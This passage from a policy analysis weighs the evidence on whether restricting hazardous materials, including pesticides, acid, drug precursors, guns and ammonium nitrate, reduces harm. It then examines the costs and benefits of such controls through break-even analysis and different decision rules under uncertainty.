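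*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of 20 earlier reviews by Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), also concludes that bans on highly hazardous pesticides reduce suicide. It rates 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, mostly because of faults in how the reviewers documented their work. The broad finding is therefore more reliable than any precise estimate of the effect.

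One reason these restrictions work is that suicidal crises are usually short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* argues that a delay can outlast the crisis, and that people often prefer one method. Terrorist plots can last much longer, as Aldawsari's did in Texas, so delay is likely to prevent a smaller share of planned attacks than of suicides. The benefit of less deadly substitutes depends less on impulsiveness, because a patient attacker also kills fewer people with a weaker weapon.

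### Acid attacks in Bangladesh

Acid attackers, like terrorists, intend to harm others, and the material they use is already dangerous when sold. In Bangladesh, many were men taking revenge on women who had rejected them. According to The Express Tribune (2019), the country had 494 reported cases in 2002, when it passed new laws, and eight in the first ten months of 2019. The Business Standard's *Triumph over terror* reports a similar fall, from a peak of 496 in 2002 to fewer than 30 a year in the six years to 2022.

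Sources on acid attacks sometimes confuse the number of attacks with the number of victims. *Acid attacks ebbed but never stopped in Bangladesh* reports 3,802 people injured in 3,422 attacks, or about 1.1 per attack, so this confusion cannot explain a fall of more than 90 per cent. A return to normal after a very bad year cannot explain it either, because it would still have left hundreds of attacks a year. The Business Standard puts the earlier level at 300 to 400.

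It is much harder to say which measure was responsible. One of the two laws of 2002 required licences to make, import, transport, store or sell acid, while the other raised the maximum penalty to death. Human Rights Watch credits survivors and women's organisations with pressing the government to act, and their campaigns may also have changed attitudes directly. Because the laws and campaigns came at about the same time and there is no comparison country, the figures are good evidence that the effort as a whole worked but only weak evidence that the licences contributed.

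### Acid attacks in Britain

Britain has also tightened its rules on corrosives. Members of the public have needed a licence to buy strong sulphuric acid since 2018, and a law has banned sales of certain corrosive products to under-18s since 2022. Yet The Independent's *Acid attacks skyrocket by 10% as campaigners warn of rise in violence* reports that police across the UK recorded 498 physical attacks in 2024, up from 454 in 2023. The charity Acid Survivors Trust International collected the figures from police forces.

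Devon & Cornwall Police (2025) counted 23 offences in 2020 and 2021 together, and 49 in 2023 and 2024. Tamar Valley Times' *Acid attack surge triggers justice concerns* reports 39 in 2025. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the pandemic kept people at home in the earlier years, and police may have become better at recording these offences.

The figures for London conflict. Newsio's *Acid attacks rise in UK* (2025) reports that attacks there fell by 78 per cent in 2024, while Waltham Forest Echo's *Fivefold increase in London acid attacks since 2023* (2026) reports a large rise. Both could be true only if attacks increased more than twentyfold after 2024, so the two figures probably measure different things.

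Counts of acid attacks depend on the definition used and on how carefully police record cases. The national definition, which the Police Service of Northern Ireland reproduces (PSNI, 2025), covers only cases in which someone throws, sprays or pours a corrosive onto another person's body with criminal intent, so counts that include threats will be higher. The City of London Police listed two attacks since 2023 and later found that one was a false alarm. Northumbria has 2 per cent of the population and about a quarter of the recorded attacks, which could mean that it has a much worse problem or that its police record more of the cases they see.

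Attacks in Britain rose after the new rules, with no sign of a fall like the one in Bangladesh. This does not show that the rules failed, because attacks might have risen further without them. The British rules are also narrower than Bangladesh's, since adults can still buy many household corrosives without a licence.

### Chemicals used to make methamphetamine

Drug producers plan ahead and look for new supplies when the old ones disappear, so they are a harder test of access controls. In mid-1995 the US authorities closed a company that was diverting precursor chemicals to illegal methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the market before and after the closure.

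| | Change after the closure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50 per cent | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35 per cent | Near their old level within 18 months |

Use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in violent or property crime. The collapse and recovery were probably too fast to be explained by a gradual change in drug habits. Shostack, in *It's hard to change a market*, quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that the operation succeeded because of "a highly concentrated input supply market", and might be hard to repeat where there are more suppliers.

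A later study examined rules closer to those governments consider for explosives precursors. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain a methamphetamine precursor. Shops had to limit purchases and keep the products out of customers' reach, and many had to check identification and keep a register. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) used the different starting dates to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. The number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state fell by 36 per cent, but the drug's price, its use and drug arrests did not change detectably. Supplies from elsewhere, especially Mexico, probably replaced the lost production.

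Dobkin and colleagues could count only the laboratories that police discovered, and a register can help police discover more. In their example, if a law halves the number of laboratories but makes each remaining one 10 per cent more likely to be found, the recorded number falls by only 45 per cent. A register of explosives precursors would have the same problem, because better detection could hide part of its success.

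Controls on drug precursors sometimes work, and their effects can last for years. In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures and judged 14 effective. These were five of the ten rules on wholesale trade, seven of the 25 on retail sales, and both closures of companies that diverted chemicals. After a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine, use of the drug fell by about 30 per cent and had recovered little eight years later. The ineffective measures covered chemicals that producers were not using, concentrated on small producers, or left suppliers free to find new sources and routes.

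In the Czech Republic, tighter rules on methamphetamine precursors had no clear effect on arrests or poisonings. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* describes a growing role for organised crime in a market that small local producers once dominated.

An armed group such as the Provisional IRA resembles these suppliers, because it needs materials continually and has people who can find new sources. A lone attacker usually has neither a continuing need nor such people. When American shops restricted cold medicines, drug users could still buy the finished drug from larger producers, but an amateur bomb-maker who cannot get ingredients has no comparable market. The 36 per cent fall in laboratories may therefore be a better guide to the effect on lone attackers than the unchanged use of the drug. A temporary shortage is less useful against lone attackers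 than against a drug market, because the market loses sales during every month of disruption, while someone planning a single attack can wait.

### Australia's 1996 gun law

Mass shootings are the closest parallel because they are rare, deadly and often planned. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments then agreed to ban civilians from owning most rapid-firing rifles and shotguns, and to tighten licensing and registration. *Mass shootings and firearm control* (2020) reports that owners surrendered about 660,000 newly restricted guns in a year, along with about 60,000 other guns.

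The public health researcher Simon Chapman and his colleagues counted 13 mass shootings between 1979 and the new law, and none in the following 22 years. They defined a mass shooting as a shooting that killed at least five people, not counting the attacker. The New Daily (2018) reports their estimate that about 16 more would have happened if the earlier rate had continued.

They then used a model of rare events to ask how likely such a record would be if the law had changed nothing. A simplified version runs as follows:

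1. The period before the law was about 17.3 years, and the period after it was 21.9 years.
2. If the rate was constant throughout, each shooting had a 44 per cent chance of falling in the earlier period.
3. The chance that all 13 did so is 0.44¹³, or about 1 in 40,000.

The University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018) reports that the researchers' own model gave odds of 1 in 200,000 for such a record if the rate of mass shootings had not changed. The Port Arthur shooting prompted the law, so it was bound to fall in the earlier period. Leaving it out of the simplified calculation still gives odds of about 1 in 18,000. The record is therefore very strong evidence that the rate fell.

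It is weaker evidence that the law caused the fall. Other things changed after 1996, and the years before it may have been unusually violent. InQld's *Why are we so deeply distressed by mass killings?* (2024) cites a study that found 14 mass shootings in Australia between 1964 and 2014. If that study used a similar definition, nearly all of them happened in the 17 years before the law, and almost none in the 15 years before that. This wave of shootings began without any loosening of the gun laws, so it could also have ended without the new law.

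#### The comparison with New Zealand

In 2011 Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker tested the law's effect by comparing mass shootings in Australia and New Zealand from 1980 to 2009. New Zealand had a similar society but still allowed many of the guns that Australia had banned. It had no mass shootings after early 1997, so they argued that the ban could not explain why Australia's had stopped too.

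Counts by the gun policy researcher Philip Alpers fit this pattern. He found 15 mass shootings in Australia and New Zealand combined in *Eleven Years of Mass Gun Killings in Australia and New Zealand, 1987-97* (1997), and 17 in *Mass Gun Killings in Australia and New Zealand, 1987-2015* (2016), which covers another 18 years. Ordinary gun killings raise a similar doubt about the law, since McPhedran, Baker and Singh found that firearm homicide fell more over the long term in New Zealand than in Australia or Canada.

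But New Zealand is too small for the comparison of mass shootings to be strong evidence. It has about a fifth of Australia's population, so at Australia's old rate per person it would average one mass shooting every six or seven years. At that rate, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of going 13 years without one, which is roughly the length of the period without mass shootings that McPhedran and Baker had to work with.

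In March 2019 an Australian living in New Zealand killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, using semi-automatic rifles of a kind banned in Australia. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns within weeks. The attack ended the period without mass shootings on which the comparison had relied, but it was the only one in 22 years. At Australia's old rate, a country would expect about three in that time, but would have one or none about 16 per cent of the time. New Zealand's record therefore cannot show whether a country without the ban also had fewer shootings.

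#### What happened later in Australia

Two months after Chapman and his colleagues published their odds, a man in Western Australia shot six members of his family. In December 2025 a father and son attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney with rifles, shotguns and pipe bombs, and killed 15 people, according to First Toil, Then the Grave's *Lies, damned lies and guns in Australia*. After Bondi, Chapman counted only these two mass shootings since the law. He gives the threshold as four deaths, but his total fits the original threshold of five, because it leaves out a 2019 shooting in Darwin that killed four people, according to InQld.

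With these two cases included, the rate fell from one mass shooting every 16 months before the law to one every 15 years after it. If the rate had stayed constant, the chance of the shootings being split this unevenly between the two periods would be about 1 in 9,000. The claim that the law had ended mass shootings was wrong, but almost 30 years of further data still show a large fall in their frequency.

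The Bondi attack also showed that the 1996 agreement has not been fully carried out. Chapman points out that Australia still lacks the working national gun registration system that the governments promised.

The law may have saved more lives by reducing ordinary gun deaths. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, an earlier paper by Chapman's group, found that gun deaths were already falling before the law and fell at least twice as fast after it. The change was clearest for suicide, while for homicide it could have been chance. The paper found no sign that people had switched to other methods.

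Mass killings by other means have continued. A driver killed six people in Melbourne in 2017 (InQld), and a man with a knife killed six in a Sydney shopping centre in 2024. Nobody knows whether either attacker would have used a gun under the old law. If so, the new law may still have reduced the number of deaths.

### When restricting a material reduces harm

Restrictions work better when people act on impulse, because the wish to act may pass during the delay, but they can also work against people who plan. If the Australian law caused even part of the fall in mass shootings, it affected people who often plan for weeks or months. Some of them may have wanted to use only one kind of weapon, just as people in a suicidal crisis often consider only one method.

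The likely substitutes matter more for planned attacks. Sri Lanka's bans saved lives mainly because the remaining pesticides were less toxic, and its bans on safer products may have done harm. A government that restricts a chemical therefore needs to know what attackers would use instead and how many people that would kill. The likely substitute for a homemade bomb depends partly on the country, because attackers can easily buy rapid-firing rifles in some countries but usually not in Britain or Australia.

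Access controls work less well against organised groups, as the drug suppliers and the Provisional IRA showed. They should therefore do more to stop people who act alone, provided that the controls cover every easy source. A rule on precursors depends on thousands of sellers to enforce it, whereas the gas industry changed the supply to whole districts at once and nobody had to refuse a sale.

A restriction can also prevent only the harm from the restricted material. Pesticides accounted for nearly half of Sri Lanka's suicides in 2011, so halving pesticide suicides saved hundreds of lives a year. CBRN weapons are used in only a tiny share of terrorist attacks, so even an equally successful control on them would prevent few deaths in most years. Controls on explosives precursors could prevent more, because bombs are much more common, though not all are homemade.

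## When a restriction is worth its cost

A control can prevent attacks and still be a bad bargain if lawful users lose more from it than potential victims gain. The usual test puts both sides in money. A control pays for itself if

**attacks prevented per year × loss per attack > yearly cost of the control**

Nobody has measured the first quantity, the counterfactual effect, for any control on hazardous materials. Governments often get round this with break-even analysis, which calculates how many attacks a rule must prevent for its benefits to equal its costs. If a licence costs $10 million a year and each attack would do $200 million of damage, the licence breaks even if it prevents one attack every 20 years. Officials then have to judge whether it is likely to do that.

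### The proposed register for ammonium nitrate

Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser and an ingredient of industrial explosives. In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh used it in a truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, most of them in a federal office building. Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security in December 2007 to regulate sales of the chemical, and the department proposed a register in August 2011.

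Under the proposal, every buyer and seller would apply for a registration number, and DHS would check applicants against the terrorist watchlist. Sellers would have to verify each buyer's number and photo identification, keep records for two years and report any theft or loss within a day.

DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Assessment* (2011) estimates that 65,000 to 106,000 people and businesses buy the chemical, and that the register would cost $43 million to $148 million a year. The central estimate is $95.5 million a year, or roughly $1,100 per buyer, although sellers and the government would bear part of the cost. Checks and paperwork at the point of sale make up 55 to 80 per cent of the total.

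Ideally, DHS would have estimated how much the register reduced the chance of an attack and how much people would pay for that reduction. It lacked the data for either estimate, so it used break-even analysis, with the Oklahoma City bombing as its example of an attack.

### How the department valued an attack

Three-quarters of the estimated loss comes from the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $60 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $6 million. Economists estimate it from surveys and from spending on safety products such as bicycle helmets. DHS used $6 million, a figure from the Department of Transportation, and stressed that this is not what any actual person's life is worth.

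DHS valued a severe injury at 18.75 per cent of a life and a moderate one at 1.55 per cent. Its medical source did not grade the injuries by severity, so DHS counted everyone who had stayed in hospital as severely injured and the rest as moderately injured.

| Loss | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 168 | $6 million | $1,008 million |
| Severe injuries | 83 | $1.125 million | $93 million |
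| Moderate injuries | 509 | $93,000 | $47 million |
| Property and other direct costs | – | – | $201 million |
| All losses | – | – | $1,349 million |

Dividing $1,349 million by the yearly cost of $95.5 million gives 14.1, so the register would break even if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years. DHS repeated the calculation with a life valued at $3.4 million and at $8.6 million, which gave 8.9 and 19.3 years. It did not combine these values with its low and high estimates of the register's cost, which would have widened the range considerably.

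| Value of a life | Register costs $43 million a year | Register costs $95.5 million | Register costs $148 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.4 million | One attack in 20 years | One in 8.9 years | One in 5.7 years |
| $6.0 million | One in 32 years | One in 14.1 years | One in 9.1 years |
| $8.6 million | One in 43 years | One in 19.3 years | One in 12.5 years |

The loss estimate of $1,349 million is probably too low. DHS acknowledged that it might not include every cost to society, such as the economic turmoil after the bombing. Official accounts put the damage to the surrounding city well above the $39 million Congress set aside for it, but DHS did not use those accounts because they mixed direct and indirect costs. It also left out the $397 million the government spent on extra security for federal buildings in the three years after the attack. Adding that sum, adjusted for inflation,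 would raise the loss to about $1.9 billion, and the register would need to prevent only one attack in 20 years.

DHS also listed compliance with the law as a benefit of issuing the rule, though compliance does not itself improve public safety. Congress had already ordered a register, so the department could use its analysis to choose between designs, but not to reject the register altogether.

### Adding the base rate

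A break-even figure means little without an estimate of how often attacks would happen. DHS gave none, because it considered the underlying risk "highly uncertain and variable over time". The Oklahoma City bombing is the only attack of its kind and scale in the United States in the 57 years from 1970 to 2026, which gives a rough rate of 1/57, or 0.0175 a year. At that rate, a register that prevented every such attack would save 0.0175 × $1,349 million, or about $24 million a year, which is a quarter of its cost. Even with the highest value of life and the lowest cost, the register would have to prevent one attack every 43 years to break even, which is more often than the estimated rate of one every 57 years.

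Later bombings do not change the count. A vehicle bomb in Nashville in December 2020 damaged dozens of buildings but killed only the bomber. In the Palm Springs case of 2025, prosecutors said that a second man had supplied ammonium nitrate, the chemical that the register would cover. But even if all four people injured there had been severely hurt, DHS's method would value their injuries at $4.5 million, about one three-hundredth of the loss in Oklahoma City.

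One attack is very little evidence, however. The highest plausible rate, at the 95 per cent level used earlier, is 0.083 attacks a year, or one every 12 years. (A two-sided interval puts it near 0.1.) The register would break even if it prevented 0.071 attacks a year, so it could still pay for itself. But even at the highest plausible rate, it would have to prevent 85 per cent of attacks. If it prevented only half, attacks would have to occur about once every seven years for it to break even, which is more often than is plausible given the record.

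The register might well miss some attackers, because it would block only people on the watchlist and those unwilling to register. The current watchlist dates from 2003, so nobody can say whether such a check would have stopped McVeigh.

A prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives a best estimate of two attacks in 57 years. At that rate, a register that stopped every attack would save $47 million a year, half its annual cost. The same prior gives about a 9 per cent chance that the true rate exceeds the break-even rate.

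This record is more useful than most because no federal register was in force at any time in the 57 years, so a register cannot explain the low number of attacks. Other safeguards, including state rules and the industry's own efforts to know its customers, may have kept the number low, but the benefit of a new rule is what it adds to existing safeguards.

The register is still only a proposal. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, listed it among planned rules in February 2024. By September 2025, DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) listed it under "long-term actions" instead, with the date of the next version "To Be Determined". CISA, the agency in charge, also describes the programme as proposed on its web page, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) quotes a budget document that mentions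 "the delay in implementing" the rule, almost two decades after Congress ordered it.

The delay has not shown that the register was unnecessary. If attacks happened at the break-even rate of one every 14 years, there would still be a 34 per cent chance of seeing none between August 2011 and December 2026.

### Mueller and Stewart's wider calculations

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied the same method to nearly all the extra money the United States had spent on domestic security since September 2001. By 2009 federal, state and local governments were spending $75 billion a year more than before, including $15 billion on intelligence. They left out private spending, passengers' delays and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which would have made the total much larger.

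They calculated the benefit of security as

**chance of a successful attack × loss from the attack × reduction in risk**

They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by 50 per cent, and that the new spending cut it by a further 45 percentage points. They consider this generous to the spending. It follows that if each attack would cost $100 million, the number of attacks a year without any of these measures would have to be at least

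**$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667**

| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks without the measures at which the spending breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | High estimate for a small successful attack | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | – | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 2001 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion in New York | One in 30 years |

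Mueller and Stewart wrote in 2011 that the new spending would have to prevent all 1,667 of the smaller attacks. That is too high. Under their formula, the spending has to prevent only 45 per cent of them, which is 750 a year, or about two a day. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart 2014) states the requirement correctly. Even 750 attacks a year is far more than anything in the American record.

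The 2014 paper reaches a similar conclusion by counting lives. It estimates that the US spends about $100 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism. If each life saved is worth $14 million, that spending has to prevent about 7,000 deaths a year to justify its cost. Islamist extremists had killed 19 people in the United States in the years since September 2001. By comparison, the Los Angeles police cost $1.3 billion a year and would justify that by saving about 185 lives, which is easy to believe in a city with some 300 homicides and a similar number of road deaths.

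If there is one attack every 57 years, an ammonium nitrate register that stopped them all would save about three lives a year, at a cost of $32 million per life saved. Mueller and Stewart cite research showing that US regulators are very reluctant to spend more than $10 million to save a life, although they sometimes do. Rules on seat belts and air bags cost about $140,000 per life saved, a limit on workers' exposure to asbestos cost $14 million, and a rule on covering waste from uranium mills cost $76 million. The register would be expensive by these standards, but less expensive than the uranium rule.

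Insurance premiums provide a separate estimate of the risk. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. From this, Mueller and Stewart infer that insurers put the chance of an attack on such a property below 1 in 30,000 a year. The true chance could be somewhat higher than the premium implies, because the US government had agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from terrorism.

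Mueller and Stewart also criticise how DHS handled probability. According to a congressional study they cite, the department often gave potential targets up to 80 points for their vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, added up to 20 points for its likelihood, and ranked them by the total. A target that nobody would attack could therefore score 80 out of 100, although it would score zero in the standard formula, which multiplies the likelihood by the loss.

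### Fear and economic disruption

Terrorism may do more harm than its deaths and damage suggest, because people fear it more than road accidents and would pay more to avoid it. Mueller and Stewart's 2014 paper allows for this fear by valuing each life at $14 million. The figure comes from research for DHS by Lisa Robinson and her colleagues, which put the value of a life at about $7 million and suggested that it might be twice as high for risks that people dread and cannot control. Even at the higher value, Mueller and Stewart found that the spending would have to prevent about 7,000 deaths a year.

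The allowance matters more for the ammonium nitrate register, because its benefits were closer to its costs. If a life is valued at $14 million and injuries are scaled in proportion, the loss from an attack like the Oklahoma City bombing rises to about $2.9 billion. A register that stopped every attack would then save $51 million a year if there were one attack every 57 years. If there were two, it would save $101 million a year, slightly more than the central estimate of the register's cost. The register can therefore be defended if one doubles the value of a life, uses the higher attack rate, and assumes that the register works almost perfectly.

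Economic disruption could also make the register worth its cost. At one attack every 57 years, a fully effective register breaks even if each attack costs $5.4 billion, about four times DHS's estimate. Mueller and Stewart put the losses from the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people, at no more than $5 billion. A large bombing in a major American city could therefore cost enough to justify the register, although it would be more damaging than the attack DHS used in its estimate.

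Much of the cost of an attack comes from how people and governments respond. The attacks of September 2001 cost about $200 billion, and the United States then fought wars that cost far more. If we expect governments to overreact, preventing an attack also prevents the overreaction, so almost any control looks worthwhile. Mueller and Stewart answer that the cheapest remedy is for governments to stay calm. They note that Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983, and won re-election the next year.

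That advice is sound for a president but of little use to an official deciding on a rule for fertiliser, who cannot control how a future government will react to an attack. The official should include the likely reaction in the estimated loss, and publish the estimate with and without it so that readers can see how much of the case for a restriction depends on expecting a bad policy after an attack.

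### Deterrence and larger attacks

Defenders of the spending can also argue that attacks are rare because of it. Mueller and Stewart reply that the spending would have to be preventing an implausibly large number of deaths. Regulators in several countries regard a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000 as unacceptable or close to it. Terrorism would have to kill more than 3,000 people a year in the United States to reach that level, as many as 18 Oklahoma City bombings would. Mueller and Stewart say that the plots exposed since September 2001 would have killed far fewer people even if all of them had succeeded.

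This answer works well for $75 billion of spending but poorly for a single cheap control. The watchlist checks at American chemical plants, which lapsed in 2023, cost the government about $500,000 a year, according to GAO. Counting only the government's cost, the checks would break even if they prevented one attack as costly as the Oklahoma City bombing every 2,700 years. Mueller and Stewart accept that particular measures may be worth their cost even though the spending as a whole is not, and they want governments to test each one separately.

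Another objection is that the worst attacks may not have happened yet. When losses have a heavy tail, the average loss can be much higher than the record suggests. For example, if the new spending cut the risk of a nuclear attack by 45 percentage points, it would be worthwhile even if such an attack would otherwise happen only once in 30 years.

Mueller and Stewart see no sign that terrorists are becoming more destructive, and they ask those who expect a sudden change to explain why it should happen. They add that anyone who fears nuclear terrorism should spend money on tracking stocks of nuclear material and running undercover operations against people who try to sell it. Guards and barriers at ordinary buildings would do little against a nuclear bomb.

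Tracking nuclear material is a way to control access to it. An argument for tracking it rather than spreading money over thousands of unlikely targets therefore supports strict control of the few materials that could cause a catastrophe.

### Costs that are easy to miss

The cost of running a scheme is usually the easiest part to estimate. But by changing what people do, a scheme can also cause deaths and other harm that its budget does not show. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that 500 more people die on the roads each year because airport security delays and charges lead Americans to drive short distances instead of flying. By their count, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide, outside war zones, in the years after September 2001.

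Buyers of fertiliser might respond to a register by switching products. DHS (2011) received comments from 33 organisations and individuals before it drafted the rule. Many expected the price of ammonium nitrate to rise and sellers to pass the increase on to farmers. Some said other fertilisers would work just as well, while others said certain crops needed ammonium nitrate. If the second group is right, the register's costs include smaller harvests. DHS's cost estimate has seven headings, from registration to inspections, and none covers lost harvests.

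Commenters also disagreed about how hard it would be to register. Some thought an online form would be quick and cheap, but others said that many farmers would have to travel or buy a computer to use it. Several feared that businesses already registered under other federal programmes would have to repeat the same checks. The time and expense are small for each person, but the total can be large when a rule covers 100,000 buyers.

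Controls on pathogens can reduce useful research. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States introduced background checks, registration and security rules for laboratories that held certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues examined the effects in a 2010 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, using published papers on anthrax and Ebola. The number of papers and researchers grew after 2002, but each paper took two to five times as much US funding as before. Researchers also left the field faster than those in a comparison field that the rules did not cover.

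The rules were probably not the only reason for the higher cost. Funding rose steeply after 2001, and a field that receives much more money may spend it on new buildings and less promising projects. But even if the rules caused only part of such an increase, the loss would be large. If a field spends $100 million a year and a rule doubles the cost of each result, the field loses research each year that would once have cost $50 million. Some of that research might have produced vaccines or treatments, which protect people from natural outbreaks as well as attacks. This loss should be counted even though no government pays a bill for it.

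Money spent on a control could also have saved lives elsewhere. Mueller and Stewart cite an expert group's estimate that $2 billion spent on vaccination and nutrition in poor countries could save more than 1.5 million lives. But cancelling a rule does not usually release money for vaccines. In DHS's estimates for the ammonium nitrate register, the government would bear only 5 to 18 per cent of the cost. Farmers and businesses would bear the rest, and would keep that money if the department dropped the rule.

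### The limits of break-even analysis

The National Academies discuss the ammonium nitrate case in an appendix to their 2018 study of explosives precursors. Under US government guidance, officials should preferably compare all costs and benefits in money, but they may use break-even analysis when they cannot put a figure on important benefits. Specialists welcomed DHS's use of break-even analysis as an improvement on earlier practice but called for the department to go further.

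The main criticism is that the method assumes a rule would prevent attacks without examining whether it would. A break-even figure is the number of attacks a rule must prevent to justify its cost, so two rules with the same cost get the same figure, even if one would stop most attackers and the other would stop none.

The method also leaves out displacement unless the analyst adds it. Suppose that the ammonium nitrate register stopped every attack with that chemical, but half of the attackers switched to another method that did half as much harm. Each prevented attack would then avoid only three-quarters of the original loss, and to break even the register would have to prevent one every 10.6 years instead of every 14.1. The National Academies consider attackers' reactions and the nature and likelihood of future attacks the two hardest things to predict.

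Break-even analysis also leaves out who pays and who benefits, so a rule can pass the test for the country as a whole and still be unfair to the people who have to follow it. Ten states, including Missouri, Alabama and Texas, used 77 per cent of the country's ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2007, according to DHS. Farmers there would pay much of the cost, while the people most at risk from a large bomb probably live and work in cities.

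Costs are easier to estimate than benefits, as the National Academies point out, but they are also uncertain. DHS's highest estimate for the register is 3.5 times its lowest, and about nine-tenths of the gap comes from uncertainty about the cost of checks and paperwork at the point of sale. A trial in one state could narrow that range within a year or two, long before anyone could learn how many attacks the register prevented.

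At a workshop in 2011, DHS staff presented a method for estimating the benefit of a restriction. It maps the safeguards that an attacker has to get past, and experts estimate how often each one fails. Suppose that, without a register, an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of escaping sellers' suspicion and then a 50 per cent chance of escaping the police, which gives a 40 per cent chance of getting past both. If experts think that 60 per cent of attackers would also get past a register, the chance falls to 24 per cent, so the register stops two-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. At DHS's central figures, it would then pay for itself only if successful attacks would otherwise happen at least once every 5.7 years.

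The result is only as accurate as the experts' guesses, and the experts have few cases to learn from. But each guess is about one safeguard, and researchers can check some of the guesses, for example by sending test buyers into shops.

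## Choosing controls when the attack rate stays uncertain

Officials usually have to decide on a control before anyone knows how many attacks it would prevent, and for rare attacks they may never find out. They can still choose sensibly, because the decision doesn't require a precise estimate of the attack rate. If a control's benefits outweigh its burdens at every plausible rate, or at none, the exact rate does not matter. When the answer does depend on the rate, two people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about the control because they follow different decision rules.

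### Three decision rules

Suppose an attack with a certain material would cost $100 billion. Officials see a 90 per cent chance that the yearly risk of an attack is 1 in 100,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. They can do nothing, spend $2 million a year on a duty to report suspicious sales, or spend $20 million a year on a strict licence. The duty would stop 30 per cent of attacks and the licence 90 per cent. The table adds the yearly cost of each control to the expected losses from the attacks it misses.

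| | If the risk is 1 in 100,000 | If the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $1.0 million | $100 million | $10.9 million |
| Duty to report | $2.7 million | $72 million | $9.6 million |
| Strict licence | $20.1 million | $30 million | $21.1 million |

People who maximise expected value choose the option with the lowest weighted average, which here is the duty to report. They argue that following this rule over many decisions prevents the most harm for the money. The rule also works without a known attack rate, since officials need only estimate how likely each rate is. But the choice can depend heavily on those weights. If officials gave the higher risk more than a 29 per cent chance, the licence would have the lowest average.

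The crudest form of precaution ignores the weights and compares the options only in the worst case. The licence is best in that case, at $30 million, so this approach would favour it even if the higher risk had a one-in-a-million chance of being real.

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a risk stirs strong emotions, people attend to how bad the outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. In one experiment, people wanted about as much money to accept a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock as to accept a shock that was certain. Sunstein's *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) applies the idea to terrorists, who exploit this neglect when they create fear out of proportion to the likely harm.

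Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He calls it "literally paralyzing" because every option carries some risk and the principle therefore forbids them all. Leaving pathogens easy to obtain might help an attacker, but restricting them might delay a vaccine.

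In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) still wants extra care in two situations. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, he advises them to buy an "option", meaning that they pay now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A government might pass a licensing law and build a database of licence holders, but not require licences until the danger looked greater. When a catastrophe is possible, he thinks special precautions against the worst case make sense.

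Such precautions work like insurance, for which people willingly pay more than their expected loss. On the weighted average, the licence in the example costs $11.5 million a year more than the duty to report, but it cuts the cost of the worse case from $72 million to $30 million. Whether that premium is reasonable depends partly on how likely the worse case is, so people applying this version of precaution must still consider probability. This version also doesn't determine the right premium, so two people who accept it can still disagree about the licence.

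Another approach is to prefer measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or useful even if nobody attacks. Its supporters see little point in arguing over a probability that nobody can measure. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether it was natural or deliberate. Suppose such a measure costs $10 million a year and brings $9 million a year in ordinary health benefits. Preventing attacks then has to save only $1 million a year. If each attack would cost $200 million, the measure breaks even by preventing one attack every 200 years. Without the health benefits, it would have to prevent one every 20 years.

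This approach can fail because a cheap measure may be too weak. In the table, the duty to report still leaves expected costs of $72 million a year if the danger is real. Reversibility helps only if governments notice that a rule is failing and are willing to repeal it.

The three rules mostly lead to the same decisions about modest controls on severe dangers, but they lead to different ones when a control is expensive and the catastrophe it guards against is very unlikely.

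### Household chemicals

Materials differ in how much harm they could do, how many people use them lawfully, and whether those people could use something else.

| | Household chemicals | Caesium irradiators | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Up to hundreds of deaths | Contamination of part of a city | A pandemic |
| Lawful users | Millions of people | Hospitals, blood banks and laboratories | Mostly laboratories |
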